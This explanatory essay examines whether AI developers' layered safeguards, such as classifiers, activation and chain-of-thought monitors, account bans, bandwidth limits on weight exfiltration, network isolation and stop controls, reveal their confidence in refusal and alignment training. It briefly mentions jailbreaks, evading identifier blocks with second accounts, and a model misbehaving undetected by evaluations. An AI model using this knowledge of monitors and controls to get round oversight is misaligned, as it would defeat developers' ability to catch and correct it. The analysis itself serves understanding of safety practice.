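# What low-tech backups reveal about AI developers' confidence in their safeguards

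## What are low-tech backups, and what do they stand behind?

Companies that build large AI models guard against both misuse and the models' own misbehaviour. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run separate software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. These techniques come out of years of research. The companies also ban accounts, pay people to read suspicious conversations, cut models off from the internet during training and keep a way to switch a model off, all of which need hardly any research.

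OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trained its Astra model to refuse disallowed requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and that Astra resists manipulation much better than its predecessor did. It is a little puzzling, then, that the company also uses bans and reviewers. It may privately doubt the training, or it may trust the training well enough and take the extra precaution anyway, as people with sound wiring still buy smoke alarms. Outsiders can see the precautions but not the deliberations behind them. The existence of a precaution doesn't settle the matter, because a precaution is worth taking whenever the loss it should prevent outweighs the money and effort it requires, and that can be true even when the main technique rarely fails. Any inference about the company's confidence first requires knowing what each measure does and which other measure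 it backs up.

A developer's primary safeguard against a harm is the technique it mainly relies on to prevent that harm. A low-tech backup is a simple measure that limits the harm if the primary safeguard fails. Engineers layer safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm, a practice they call defence in depth. OpenAI uses the phrase as the heading for the main part of *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post that follows a model from research to public release.

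Fuller accounts are in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI calls the card for its GPT-5.6 models a "detailed report", which is a fair description of system cards in general. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts Anthropic's card for those two models at 319 pages. Developers write the cards themselves, so a card is evidence of both what the company did and how it wants to describe it.

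### The primary safeguards

Alignment training shapes what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it closely. OpenAI focused Astra's alignment training on respecting security restrictions and staying within the scope the user had authorised. Refusal training is narrower and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Both are called "model-level safeguards" because they change the model. Refusal training is well known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get the model to help anyway. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that any model built by deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without redesign. It aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

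A classifier is a separate model that reads requests, answers or internal activity and flags or blocks dangerous ones. It is a system-level safeguard because it leaves the main model unchanged. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the two Anthropic products in its title are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. Anthropic described the technique in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It trains its classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers check both the user's input and the model's output, and block a narrow class of content.

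Some classifiers read a model's activations instead of its words. Activations are the numerical values that the model's artificial neurons take on while it computes an answer, and certain patterns in them can indicate that the model is about to produce harmful text. When Astra's activation classifiers detect such a pattern, the system holds back the answer while a second check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for every model because the patterns differ from one model to the next.

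Another monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as transferring sensitive data without permission. It reviews the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, includes the hope that future models will be so well aligned that nothing ever triggers the monitor. This monitor is therefore a backup, but not a low-tech one, since it covers all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost".

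### The plainer measures

The simplest backup is a blocklist, a list of things that a system should reject outright. OpenAI uses blocklists against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions hash-matching and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material online. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The system compares the hash of an incoming file with those of files that investigators have already identified, without analysing what the picture shows. A match is strong evidence, but the method misses any image that nobody has catalogued yet. A classifier can catch some of those images, and OpenAI runs one called Safer, from the American non-profit Thorn.

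Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that surround it. Because the weights take up so much storage, stealing them under this rate limit would take a long time and show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can then block.

Human reviewers and account penalties back up the classifiers. According to the Astra card, accounts that cross set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter filters to it, withdraw its access to advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) adds that the company may notify the police in egregious cases. OpenAI calls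 account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because a person defending a computer network may ask for much the same help as a person attacking one. To address this, it offers trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get, while monitoring continues and the most dangerous kinds of help remain off limits.

The remaining backups act on the model more than on the user. Network isolation keeps a model, typically one in training or testing, off the internet, and stop controls halt it. According to a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models offline, halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI had explained in July 2026 that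 it wants to be able to intervene, pause or roll back because test conditions never perfectly match real use, so some problems will appear only once a model is in use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes the company's account of an earlier case, in which an internal model showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

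Finally, a developer can hold back a model. OpenAI says in a footnote to its 2025 post on biology that its safety process can mean delaying a release, limiting who may use a model or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users". In summer 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on the protections.

The company that adopts a backup does not always pay for it, or not alone.

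| Backup | Failure it catches | What it costs | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklists and hash-matching | The model or a classifier misses material that investigators already know | Constant upkeep of the lists | The developer and the organisations that compile the lists |
| Rate limits | An attacker gets past the access controls and starts to copy data out | Slower transfers; engineering work to map legitimate traffic | The developer's own staff |
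| Account bans | A user keeps trying until something gets through | Lost custom; mistaken bans | The developer, and innocent users who share or resemble a banned account |
| Human review | Automated systems misjudge an ambiguous case | Wages, delay and some loss of privacy | The developer, and users whose conversations reviewers read |
| Vetted access | Filters cannot tell a legitimate expert from an attacker | Identity checks, applications and waiting | Researchers and security staff, above all those whom the developer has not yet approved |
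| Network isolation | A model in training or testing acts outside its task | Research without live online tools | The developer's researchers |
| Stop controls | Harmful behaviour appears once work is under way | Interrupted tasks; staff on call | Users with long-running jobs, and the developer |
| Withheld or delayed release | The other layers are not yet good enough | Lost revenue and lost benefits | The developer and everyone who would have used the model |

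### One request, traced through the layers

Suppose a small firm has built a study aid for biology students on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to its models. A user asks for help with a dangerous pathogen. The model will most likely refuse. If the user has found a jailbreak and the model begins to comply, classifiers are the next safeguard. In Astra's case, a fast classifier first checks whether the conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a second, reasoning model, which places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

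OpenAI's developer documentation describes a procedure for users who persist with risky requests, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

The organisation here is the software firm, not the person who asked, so one persistent user could cause every student to lose the service. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that firms attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code that represents one end user without revealing a name, and it lets OpenAI act against that user alone. As a mild first step, OpenAI may hold back the user's answers until an additional check has passed. If it is highly confident of a violation,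 it blocks the identifier from its models altogether. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct. The block also depends on the firm, because a user who can open a second account gets a second identifier. OpenAI asks firms to prevent this.

The seven-day cut-off is a backup against persistent attempts to get help with biological weapons. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that it worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and refusals, blocks and bans hinder the attacker along the way. The cut-off would be nearly useless against harm that a model can do in one sitting, such as breaking into a computer system. For that, OpenAI relies on monitors that can pause the work within the session. These monitors run alongside the model, so a harmful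 action can occur before they intervene, as OpenAI acknowledges.

### Backup to what?

In the sequence just described, the classifier backs up refusal training, and the warning and the cut-off back up the classifier. So does human review, when OpenAI passes a flagged account to a person. "Backup" is therefore a relative term. A layer is a backup to another layer, against a particular harm, and the same device may be primary in one place and secondary in another. Fable 5.1 differs from Mythos 5.1 in its classifiers, so it is natural to regard them as the primary safeguard against the misuse that Fable blocks and Mythos allows. For known abuse images the usual order more or less reverses, because the list is more dependable and the classifier covers images that aren't on it. Refusal training does nothing to stop the theft of weights. Anthropic's first defences against that include a rule that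 two people must authorise access, and the bandwidth limit backs them up.

An outsider can't tell from a ban alone whether the developer doubts its refusal training, its classifier, or neither. A second layer also adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, so OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards".

A low-tech measure has a simple mechanism, but it can still burden users or require a lot of work. When a classifier flagged a biology question to Anthropic's Fable 5, the system switched to a less capable model. This burdened ordinary users, and Mowshowitz found the range of questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. The bandwidth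 limit was laborious because it required Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

A crude mechanism can also be strong. A cap on outgoing data works if it is low enough, without having to recognise an attacker or interpret a request. Anthropic described its controls in 2025 as preliminary, but it expects eventually to set the limit so low that even an intruder who had otherwise compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy out the model weights before being detected.

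## When does adding a backup show what a developer believes?

Anthropic built its bandwidth limit when it could have relied on the two-person rule alone. Economists use choices like this to infer what people want, whatever they say they want, and call the method revealed preference. A shopper who takes pears when apples cost the same shows that she likes pears at least as much as apples.

### From choices to beliefs

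The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by the utility that goods gave the buyer, which nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed to start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). He would work from choices alone and require only that they be consistent. Under the usual test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks x when y is also on offer must never pick y alone from any selection that includes x. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (Hausman 2023) explains that if she passes, an economist can construct a complete ranking from her choices, and she behaves as if she were always taking the highest item available.

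Historians disagree about how far Samuelson meant to exclude the mind from economics. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured ordinal utility, which keeps preference rankings and drops only the measurement of satisfaction. But the more radical reading caught on and drew the criticism.

Amartya Sen made an early and influential attack on revealed preference theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He wrote that the point of the approach lies in assuming that choices reveal something, "not in doing away with the notion of underlying preferences". If so, it matters why people choose as they do. But the theory judges consistency by the choices themselves, "without any reference to any underlying motivation", as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes it. The Stanford encyclopedia gives an example in the spirit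 of Sen's later work. Erna, a dinner guest, politely declines the last piece of fruit in the bowl, an apple. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. These choices are perfectly ordinary, yet they break the theory's consistency axiom, and an observer who saw only her refusal would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care for apples.

Hausman objects that choice can't define preference, because choices also depend on beliefs. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so his options include eloping with her. If choice defined preference, we would have to say that Romeo would rather die than elope with Juliet, when he just doesn't know that he could. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without premises about beliefs, or beliefs from choices without premises about preferences.

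Some economists and philosophers reply that "preference" in economics is a technical term for a pattern in someone's choices, not a state of mind. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out a standard objection, which is that economists use preferences to explain choices, and a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. Even if the technical meaning survives this objection, it doesn't help us tell whether OpenAI trusts its classifiers. If "distrusts its classifiers" meant "adds backups", adding a backup could not be evidence of distrust, because it would be the same thing.

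So the outsider has to apply Hausman's point in reverse. An economist who studies shoppers usually assumes that they know what they are buying, and works out what they want. An AI developer's wants are fairly plain, at least in outline. It would much rather its model didn't help anyone make a pathogen. The outsider has to work out how likely the developer thinks its safeguards are to fail. Adding a backup doesn't settle this, just as someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may be wearing shoes that rain would ruin. The outsider also needs to know how bad the developer thinks a failure would be, how much of the damage the backup would prevent, and what the backup costs.

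### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to work out at what forecast probability a given user should take precautions. Suppose the organisers of a picnic can hire a tent for $100, and rain without a tent would cost them $1,000 in spoiled food and refunds. The tent is worth hiring when the chance of rain is above $100/$1,000, or 10 per cent. The model also works backwards. A passer-by who sees the tent and knows both sums can tell that the organisers put the chance of rain above 10 per cent, but not whether they put it at 15 or 90 per cent.

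A tent keeps off all the rain, whereas most backups prevent only part of a loss, so the version for AI safeguards needs one more quantity. Let *p* be the chance, as the developer sees it, that everything upstream of the backup fails in a given year. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, *r* the share of the loss that the backup would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of the backup. Without the backup, the developer expects to lose *p* × *L* a year. With it, the developer pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The backup is the cheaper course if

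*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. This is the cost-loss rule. Dividing by *rL* gives what an outsider can infer when a developer that follows the rule adds a backup:

*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The result is a lower bound on *p*, which is very low for a cheap backup. In one invented example, a simple filter costs $1 million a year and would prevent 5 per cent of a $10 billion loss. In another, an extensive programme of human checks costs $500 million a year and would prevent half of the same loss. The table also gives the results for a loss ten times as large.

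| Invented backup | *C* | *r* | *L* | Adding it shows only that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | $1 million | 5% | $10 billion | *p* > 0.2% |
| Heavy human checks | $500 million | 50% | $10 billion | *p* > 10% |
| Simple filter | $1 million | 5% | $100 billion | *p* > 0.02% |
| Heavy human checks | $500 million | 50% | $100 billion | *p* > 1% |

At the lower stakes, a developer would buy the filter whether it expected its safeguards to fail once in 400 years or next month, so an outsider learns almost nothing about the developer's confidence from seeing the filter. The outsider learns a good deal from seeing human checks, because at those stakes they are worth their cost only to a developer who expects a failure more often than once a decade.

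The lower half of the table matters when a developer adds a new backup. Suppose a company puts *p* at 2 per cent both this year and last. Last year it thought a failure would cost $10 billion, so the human checks would have saved it an expected $100 million a year, and it declined to pay $500 million for them. This year its model is more capable and has more users, and it thinks a failure would cost $100 billion. The same checks now save an expected $1 billion, so the company buys them, even though its trust in the safeguards hasn't changed. The checks would be worth buying even if that trust had grown, because at a *p* of 1.5 per cent they would still save $750 million. In that case, an outsider who took the purchase as a sign of falling confidence would be wrong.

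A fall in price has the same effect. If software took over most of the reading and brought the price of the checks down to $50 million a year, the floor at the original stakes would drop from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Some developers who had sensibly declined the checks before would now buy them.

Because *p* is the chance that harm gets as far as the backup, it depends on the attackers as well as on the safeguards. One developer might put *p* at 10 per cent because it is certain of a serious attempt every year and thinks its safeguards stop nine in ten. Another might reach the same figure because it expects such an attempt in only one year out of five but thinks its safeguards stop only half. The second developer has far less faith in its safeguards, yet the cost-loss rule treats the two alike.

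When several layers come before the backup, *p* depends on whether they tend to fail against the same attempts. Suppose a developer thinks refusal training and a classifier would each fail against 30 per cent of serious attempts. Both would fail against 9 per cent if the failures are independent, but against 30 per cent if any trick that beats one also beats the other. A developer might therefore add account bans because it suspects that its layers share a weakness, even if its opinion of each layer hasn't changed.

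### Backups that a developer leaves out

The rule also applies to backups that a developer could have added but didn't. Declining one shows that *p* < *C*/(*rL*), which is an upper limit on *p*, whereas adding it would have shown a lower limit. If a developer installs the invented filter but declines the human checks, its *p* is between 0.2 and about 10.5 per cent. The upper limit is 10.5 rather than 10 per cent because the filter has already removed a twentieth of the loss that the checks could prevent. This range is wide, but a single decision would have given only one of its limits.

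Leaving out a backup reveals the most about a developer's beliefs when the backup is cheap. If *p* is 1 per cent, the filter would cost $1 million a year and save an expected $5 million. A developer that has considered the filter and still leaves it out must think its safeguards fail less than once in 500 years. But people often overlook cheap precautions, so an omission shows confidence only if the developer knew of the backup, could have had it working, and weighed its cost against its benefit.

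It also matters what else the developer has in place. Suppose it already runs a stop control that it expects to prevent nine-tenths of a $10 billion loss. The human checks would prevent half of the remaining $1 billion, or $500 million, which is what they cost. The developer would gain nothing by buying them even if it were certain that its primary safeguard would fail this year, so their absence is consistent with any value of *p*. An outsider therefore needs a fairly full list of the developer's other backups to infer anything from a missing one, but companies have good reasons to keep some of their security measures secret.

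### The same inference in Bayes' terms

The cost-loss rule assumes that the developer does the calculation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, requires less. The outsider only needs to estimate how often developers who trust their safeguards would add a given measure, and how often developers who distrust them would.

Suppose 100 developers trust their primary safeguards and 100 don't. An outsider who knows only this would give a 50 per cent chance that a developer picked at random is distrustful. If 85 of the trusting developers and 95 of the distrustful ones run a blocklist, learning that a developer runs one should raise that probability to about 53 per cent (95 of 180). If only 10 of the trusting developers but 60 of the distrustful ones take a costly measure, learning that a developer has taken it should raise the probability from 50 per cent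 to about 86 (60 of 70).

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two rates, which is about 1.1 for the blocklist and 6 for the costly measure. Expense matters only because it usually raises this ratio by deterring companies that see little need for the measure, which is also the idea behind costly signals. An expensive measure that all developers took regardless would provide no evidence of what they believe.

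When nearly every developer takes a measure, its absence is more informative than its presence. Blocklists are used by 180 developers, and of the 20 without one, 15 are trusting and five are distrustful. The absence of a blocklist therefore lowers the probability that a developer is distrustful from 50 per cent to 25. The costly measure is more informative when present. It raises that probability to 86 per cent, whereas its absence lowers it only to about 31 per cent, because 40 of the 130 developers without it are distrustful.

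Ten plain measures, such as a blocklist, a rate limit and a ban policy, may provide little more evidence than one. If each were a separate piece of evidence with the blocklist's ratio, ten would raise the suspicion from 50 per cent to about 75. But they aren't separate, because the same security team probably chose all of them, perhaps from a single industry checklist. A company that has the first nine will very likely have the tenth, whatever it thinks of its classifiers.

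These percentages are also invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and an outsider would first have to know which of them trust their safeguards before counting how many of those add a given backup.

### What economists learn from spending on safety

The nearest thing to a tested method comes from economists who study how much people will pay to avoid harm. They call spending on things like smoke alarms and water filters averting expenditure, and the OECD counts this behaviour among the three main sources for revealed preference estimates. The reasoning, according to *Self-Protection and Averting Behavior* (2004), is that people keep buying protection as long as the gain in safety is worth the money, time and bother. The evidence it reviews includes driving speeds, protective equipment, the crashworthiness of cars, and how near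 people live to toxic waste sites.

Economists often use what people pay for safety to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $30 for a device that lowers their own chance of dying by one in 10,000. Together they have paid $300,000 to prevent one expected death, so they value preventing it at $300,000 or more. The economist here applies the cost-loss rule, taking the probability as given to find the value of avoiding the loss. Someone studying an AI developer would have to take the loss as given and use the rule to find the probability.

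*Mismeasuring the value of statistical life* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2009) describes a worker choosing among three jobs that differ only in pay and danger. One pays $25,000 and kills one worker in a million each year, the next pays $28,000 and kills two, and the last pays $30,000 and kills three. The worker takes the middle job. An extra $3,000 was evidently enough to make up for one more chance in a million of dying, and a further $2,000 was not, so the two rejected jobs show that the worker's price for that risk is between $2,000 and $3,000. A developer that adopts one backup and declines another reveals the same kind of range.

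Grüne-Yanoff, a critic of the method, lists its assumptions. The worker must be rational and choose out of self-interest. All deaths must count equally, whatever their cause. The researcher must know everything else that affects pay, and the usual calculation also assumes that the wage premium rises linearly with risk. Real choices don't always fit these assumptions. A son may become a miner because his father was one, in which case his wage is little evidence of how he feels about danger.

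Above all, the researcher has to know what people believe about the risk. Most studies use accident statistics and assume that people's beliefs roughly match them. Killeen (2025), in *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods*, tested that assumption on motorcycle-taxi passengers in Nairobi, hardly any of whom wore helmets. Some passengers were told that a helmet cuts the risk of dying by 42 per cent, and others were told 70 per cent; both figures come from real research. Killeen then asked how likely they thought a helmet was to save their own life, and offered them a choice between a free helmet and cash. The lower figure lowered the average estimate from 2.22 to 1.41 per cent and reduced the amount of cash passengers would give up for a helmet by about $3.

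Killeen used changes like this to estimate the value of a statistical life at $224, about 5 per cent of a year's income. Two common methods that use accident statistics instead of beliefs gave answers outside the experiment's margin of error. This could happen because passengers' beliefs about risk differed from the statistics. Passengers reported twice the risk if it had rained on the day of the survey, and frequent riders, who were in more danger, did not report more risk than the rest.

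The experiment worked because Killeen could ask people about one of the two unknowns and shift it by handing out information at random, which made it possible to find the other. Nobody can do this with an AI company, so an outsider would have to use the company's public statements or an independent estimate of the harm to guess how bad the company thinks a failure would be.

### Where the method breaks down for AI developers

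The condition that fails most clearly is that whoever pays for the protection also suffers the loss. A motorcycle passenger who goes without a helmet risks her own head, but an AI developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital network bears only part of the damage, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Suppose a failure would do $10 billion of harm, and the company expects to bear $500 million of it and ignores the rest. The floor for the simple filter then rises from 0.2 per cent to 4 per cent. The human checks would save the company at most $250 million and cost twice that, so they aren't worth buying to the company at any value of *p*.

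An outsider who used the full $10 billion would conclude from the filter only that *p* is above 0.2 per cent, when it shows that *p* is above 4 per cent. They would also conclude from the missing human checks that *p* is below 10 per cent, when the absence of those checks shows nothing about *p*. Both mistakes make the company look more confident in its safeguards than the evidence warrants. The error gets worse as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has, however much the public loses. The outsider would also have to know how much weight the company gives to strangers, since it may care about them for their own sake, as many people at AI companies say they do.

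Costs can also fall on other people, and then the error runs the other way, because the total cost of a backup overstates what the company gave up. Suppose that most of the $500 million cost of human checks is delay and annoyance for users who have no better alternative, and that the company itself bears only $50 million. If a $10 billion loss would fall entirely on the company, buying the checks shows only that *p* is above 1 per cent, not that it is above 10 per cent.

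Another condition is that people buy the protection only to be protected. Most people buy air conditioners to keep cool, so economists who attributed the whole price to keeping out polluted air would overestimate how much buyers mind pollution. Similarly, rate limits save computing capacity as well as slowing attackers, and a backup may please a regulator or look good in the press. If *B* is the yearly value of these other benefits, the developer adds the backup when *prL* + *B* > *C*. If *B* alone exceeds *C*, the developer would add it even if *p* were zero.

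The outsider also has to use the developer's own estimate of how well the backup works, even if it is wrong. Suppose the company believes its filter would prevent 5 per cent of the loss, but the true figure is 1 per cent. An outsider who had tested the filter and put the true figure into the formula would conclude that the company's *p* is above 1 per cent. But the company bought the filter based on its own estimate, so the purchase shows only that *p* is above 0.2.

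The size of the loss also affects what a backup shows. Grüne-Yanoff notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life hold only for small changes in small risks, because people tend to refuse any sum to accept near-certain death. The cost-loss rule likewise assumes that a developer cares only about average losses, which is doubtful for a company that a single failure could destroy. Such a company might well pay more than the expected loss to remove the danger, as homeowners do when they insure against fire, and its floor for *p* would then be lower than the formula gives. A board that judged every option by its worst outcome would add any backup that softened the worst case, however unlikely it thought that case was, so we could infer nothing about *p* from its purchases.

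Finally, a company is made up of people who may hold different beliefs. The Stanford encyclopedia reports that some philosophers deny that institutions have preferences as states of mind, while allowing that their behaviour may look like choice from a ranking. On another view, an institution's preferences are real to the extent that they help to explain and predict what it does. On either view, outsiders face a practical difficulty because different people in a company decide on different backups. Suppose the head of security thinks *p* is 1 per cent, the chief executive thinks it is 0.1 per cent, and the head of security can spend up to $5 million without asking. The company will have the simple filter, which the chief executive would not have bought. It won't have the human checks, since neither of them thinks *p* is anywhere near 10 per cent. The filter shows what the head of security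 believes, and an outsider would be wrong to attribute that belief to the person who decides whether to release the next model.

Larger decisions usually involve several people, and a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. Suppose three executives have money for one measure and must choose among human review, a rate limit and a delayed release. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the rate limit, then the delay, then review. The third prefers the delay, then review, then the rate limit. Two of the three favour review over the rate limit, two favour the rate limit over the delay, and two favour the delay over review. If they vote on one pair and then vote between the winner and the third measure, the third measure always wins, so the company's choice depends on who set the order of the votes.

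## What else could explain the same backup?

Even if outsiders knew what a backup such as a blocklist cost the developer and how much harm it could prevent, they would still have to work out why the developer added it, because different motives could lead to the same blocklist. The developer may doubt its primary safeguard. It may be following ordinary engineering practice, in which designers add a second layer however good the first one is. Or it may be thinking of lawmakers, courts and newspapers, in which case its engineers' opinion of the safeguard hardly matters.

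### Doubt

The best evidence that backups reflect doubt about safeguards comes from inside a developer. In *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman compares aligning an early human-level AI system to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers along the gutters keep badly aimed balls in the lane. Bowman wants developers to train a model as well as they can and then audit it with many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Developers would also monitor the model after release, as a second set of safeguards.

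Bowman's reasons are that ordinary training might well produce a misaligned model, that researchers are unlikely to understand the problem in time to predict which attempts will work, and that no single detection method will be "robust enough to rely on". Bowman concedes that the approach "largely gives up" on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and expects the field's understanding to look more like today's machine-learning engineering than like aerospace engineering. The plan had already shaped major parts of Anthropic's safety research when the essay came out. Anyone who infers from Anthropic's layers of monitoring that the company doesn't fully trust its training can therefore cite one of its own researchers in support.

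But Bowman mostly doubts how much a developer can know, which is different from expecting failure. Bowman calls alignment "likely to be tractable" with existing techniques and expects half a dozen well-built bumpers to catch any catastrophic misalignment in systems of roughly human ability. In terms of the cost-loss rule, Bowman is unsure what *p* is but could still have a low best guess.

Uncertainty about *p* affects what a developer should pay for some safeguards more than others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that its *p* is 0.1 per cent and a one-in-ten chance that it is 10 per cent, which makes its overall *p* about 1.1 per cent. It should pay no more for a stop control than a developer certain of 1.1 per cent, because the control would save both the same amount on average. It should pay more for an audit, which could show which of the two figures is right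 while there is still time to retrain. Uncertainty of Bowman's kind therefore explains audits and monitors well, but blocklists poorly.

Bowman's essay also makes it harder to read bumpers as a sign of doubt. Bowman argues that building bumpers is the easier route to most levels of confidence that a developer could reach in the near future. If so, a developer content with modest assurance and one that insists on a great deal would both build them, and an outsider couldn't tell the two apart by their bumpers. We know about Bowman's doubts from the essay, not from the bumpers.

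### Ordinary engineering

Engineers in dangerous industries add backups even to parts they trust. In guidance from 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration told aircraft designers to assume that any single component could fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". US nuclear regulations require a power reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, each working on a different principle. A designer who is certain that the control rods will work must still install the other system, so its presence doesn't show that the designer doubted the rods.

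One reason for these rules is that testing can rarely justify great confidence in a single safeguard. Suppose testers attack a safeguard *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of that result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*n*. By the usual statistical standard, the highest plausible failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the safeguard fails at most once in a million attempts, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

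Two layers that fail independently need far fewer test attempts. About 3,000 clean attempts on each would support a failure rate of one in a thousand for each, and those rates multiply to one in a million. The joint claim is slightly less certain, but it takes 6,000 attempts instead of three million. So a designer who sincerely believes that the first layer fails once in a million times still has a reason to add another, because two layers make that rate much easier to demonstrate to somebody else. A regulator can't inspect the designer's beliefs, and confident designers have sometimes been wrong, so it makes sense for the rule not to depend on confidence.

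AI developers can't simply apply this arithmetic. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates doesn't work if one trick defeats both. The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble the tests, but attackers look for whatever the testers didn't try. A clean test record therefore gives even less support for relying on one layer, which strengthens the case for having several.

The closest thing to an industry statement of this view is a report by the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety. It describes the mitigations the Forum's members commonly use, in both the model and the surrounding system, and documents the known limitations of these methods. Companies that jointly list the weaknesses of methods they all use are hardly admitting to a private worry. The Forum doesn't argue that outsiders can learn nothing about a developer's confidence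 from a backup, although that would be a natural next step.

Ordinary engineering caution explains a second layer better than it explains a fifth. If one aircraft maker gave a part four backups where its competitors used one, people would reasonably ask what it knew about the part. The same question applies to AI, but it is harder to answer because the industry has no standard practice against which a worried company's extra backups would stand out.

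### Law, liability and reputation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), following the code involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the part on safety and security.

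That part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks. Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users, but the company decides which to use. Every signatory must also leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates its safeguards, even if it thinks they are excellent. The code is stricter about the theft of model weights, requiring signatories to adopt listed security measures or alternatives that achieve the same ends.

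The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their risk obligations.

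California leaves even more to the company. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (*California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework must cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model escapes oversight inside the company (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as leaving companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. But the law does bind a company to what it has published. A company that freely chose a backup in January may still have it in June because dropping it would first require revising the framework in public. In that case, keeping the backup shows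 less about the company's beliefs than adopting it did.

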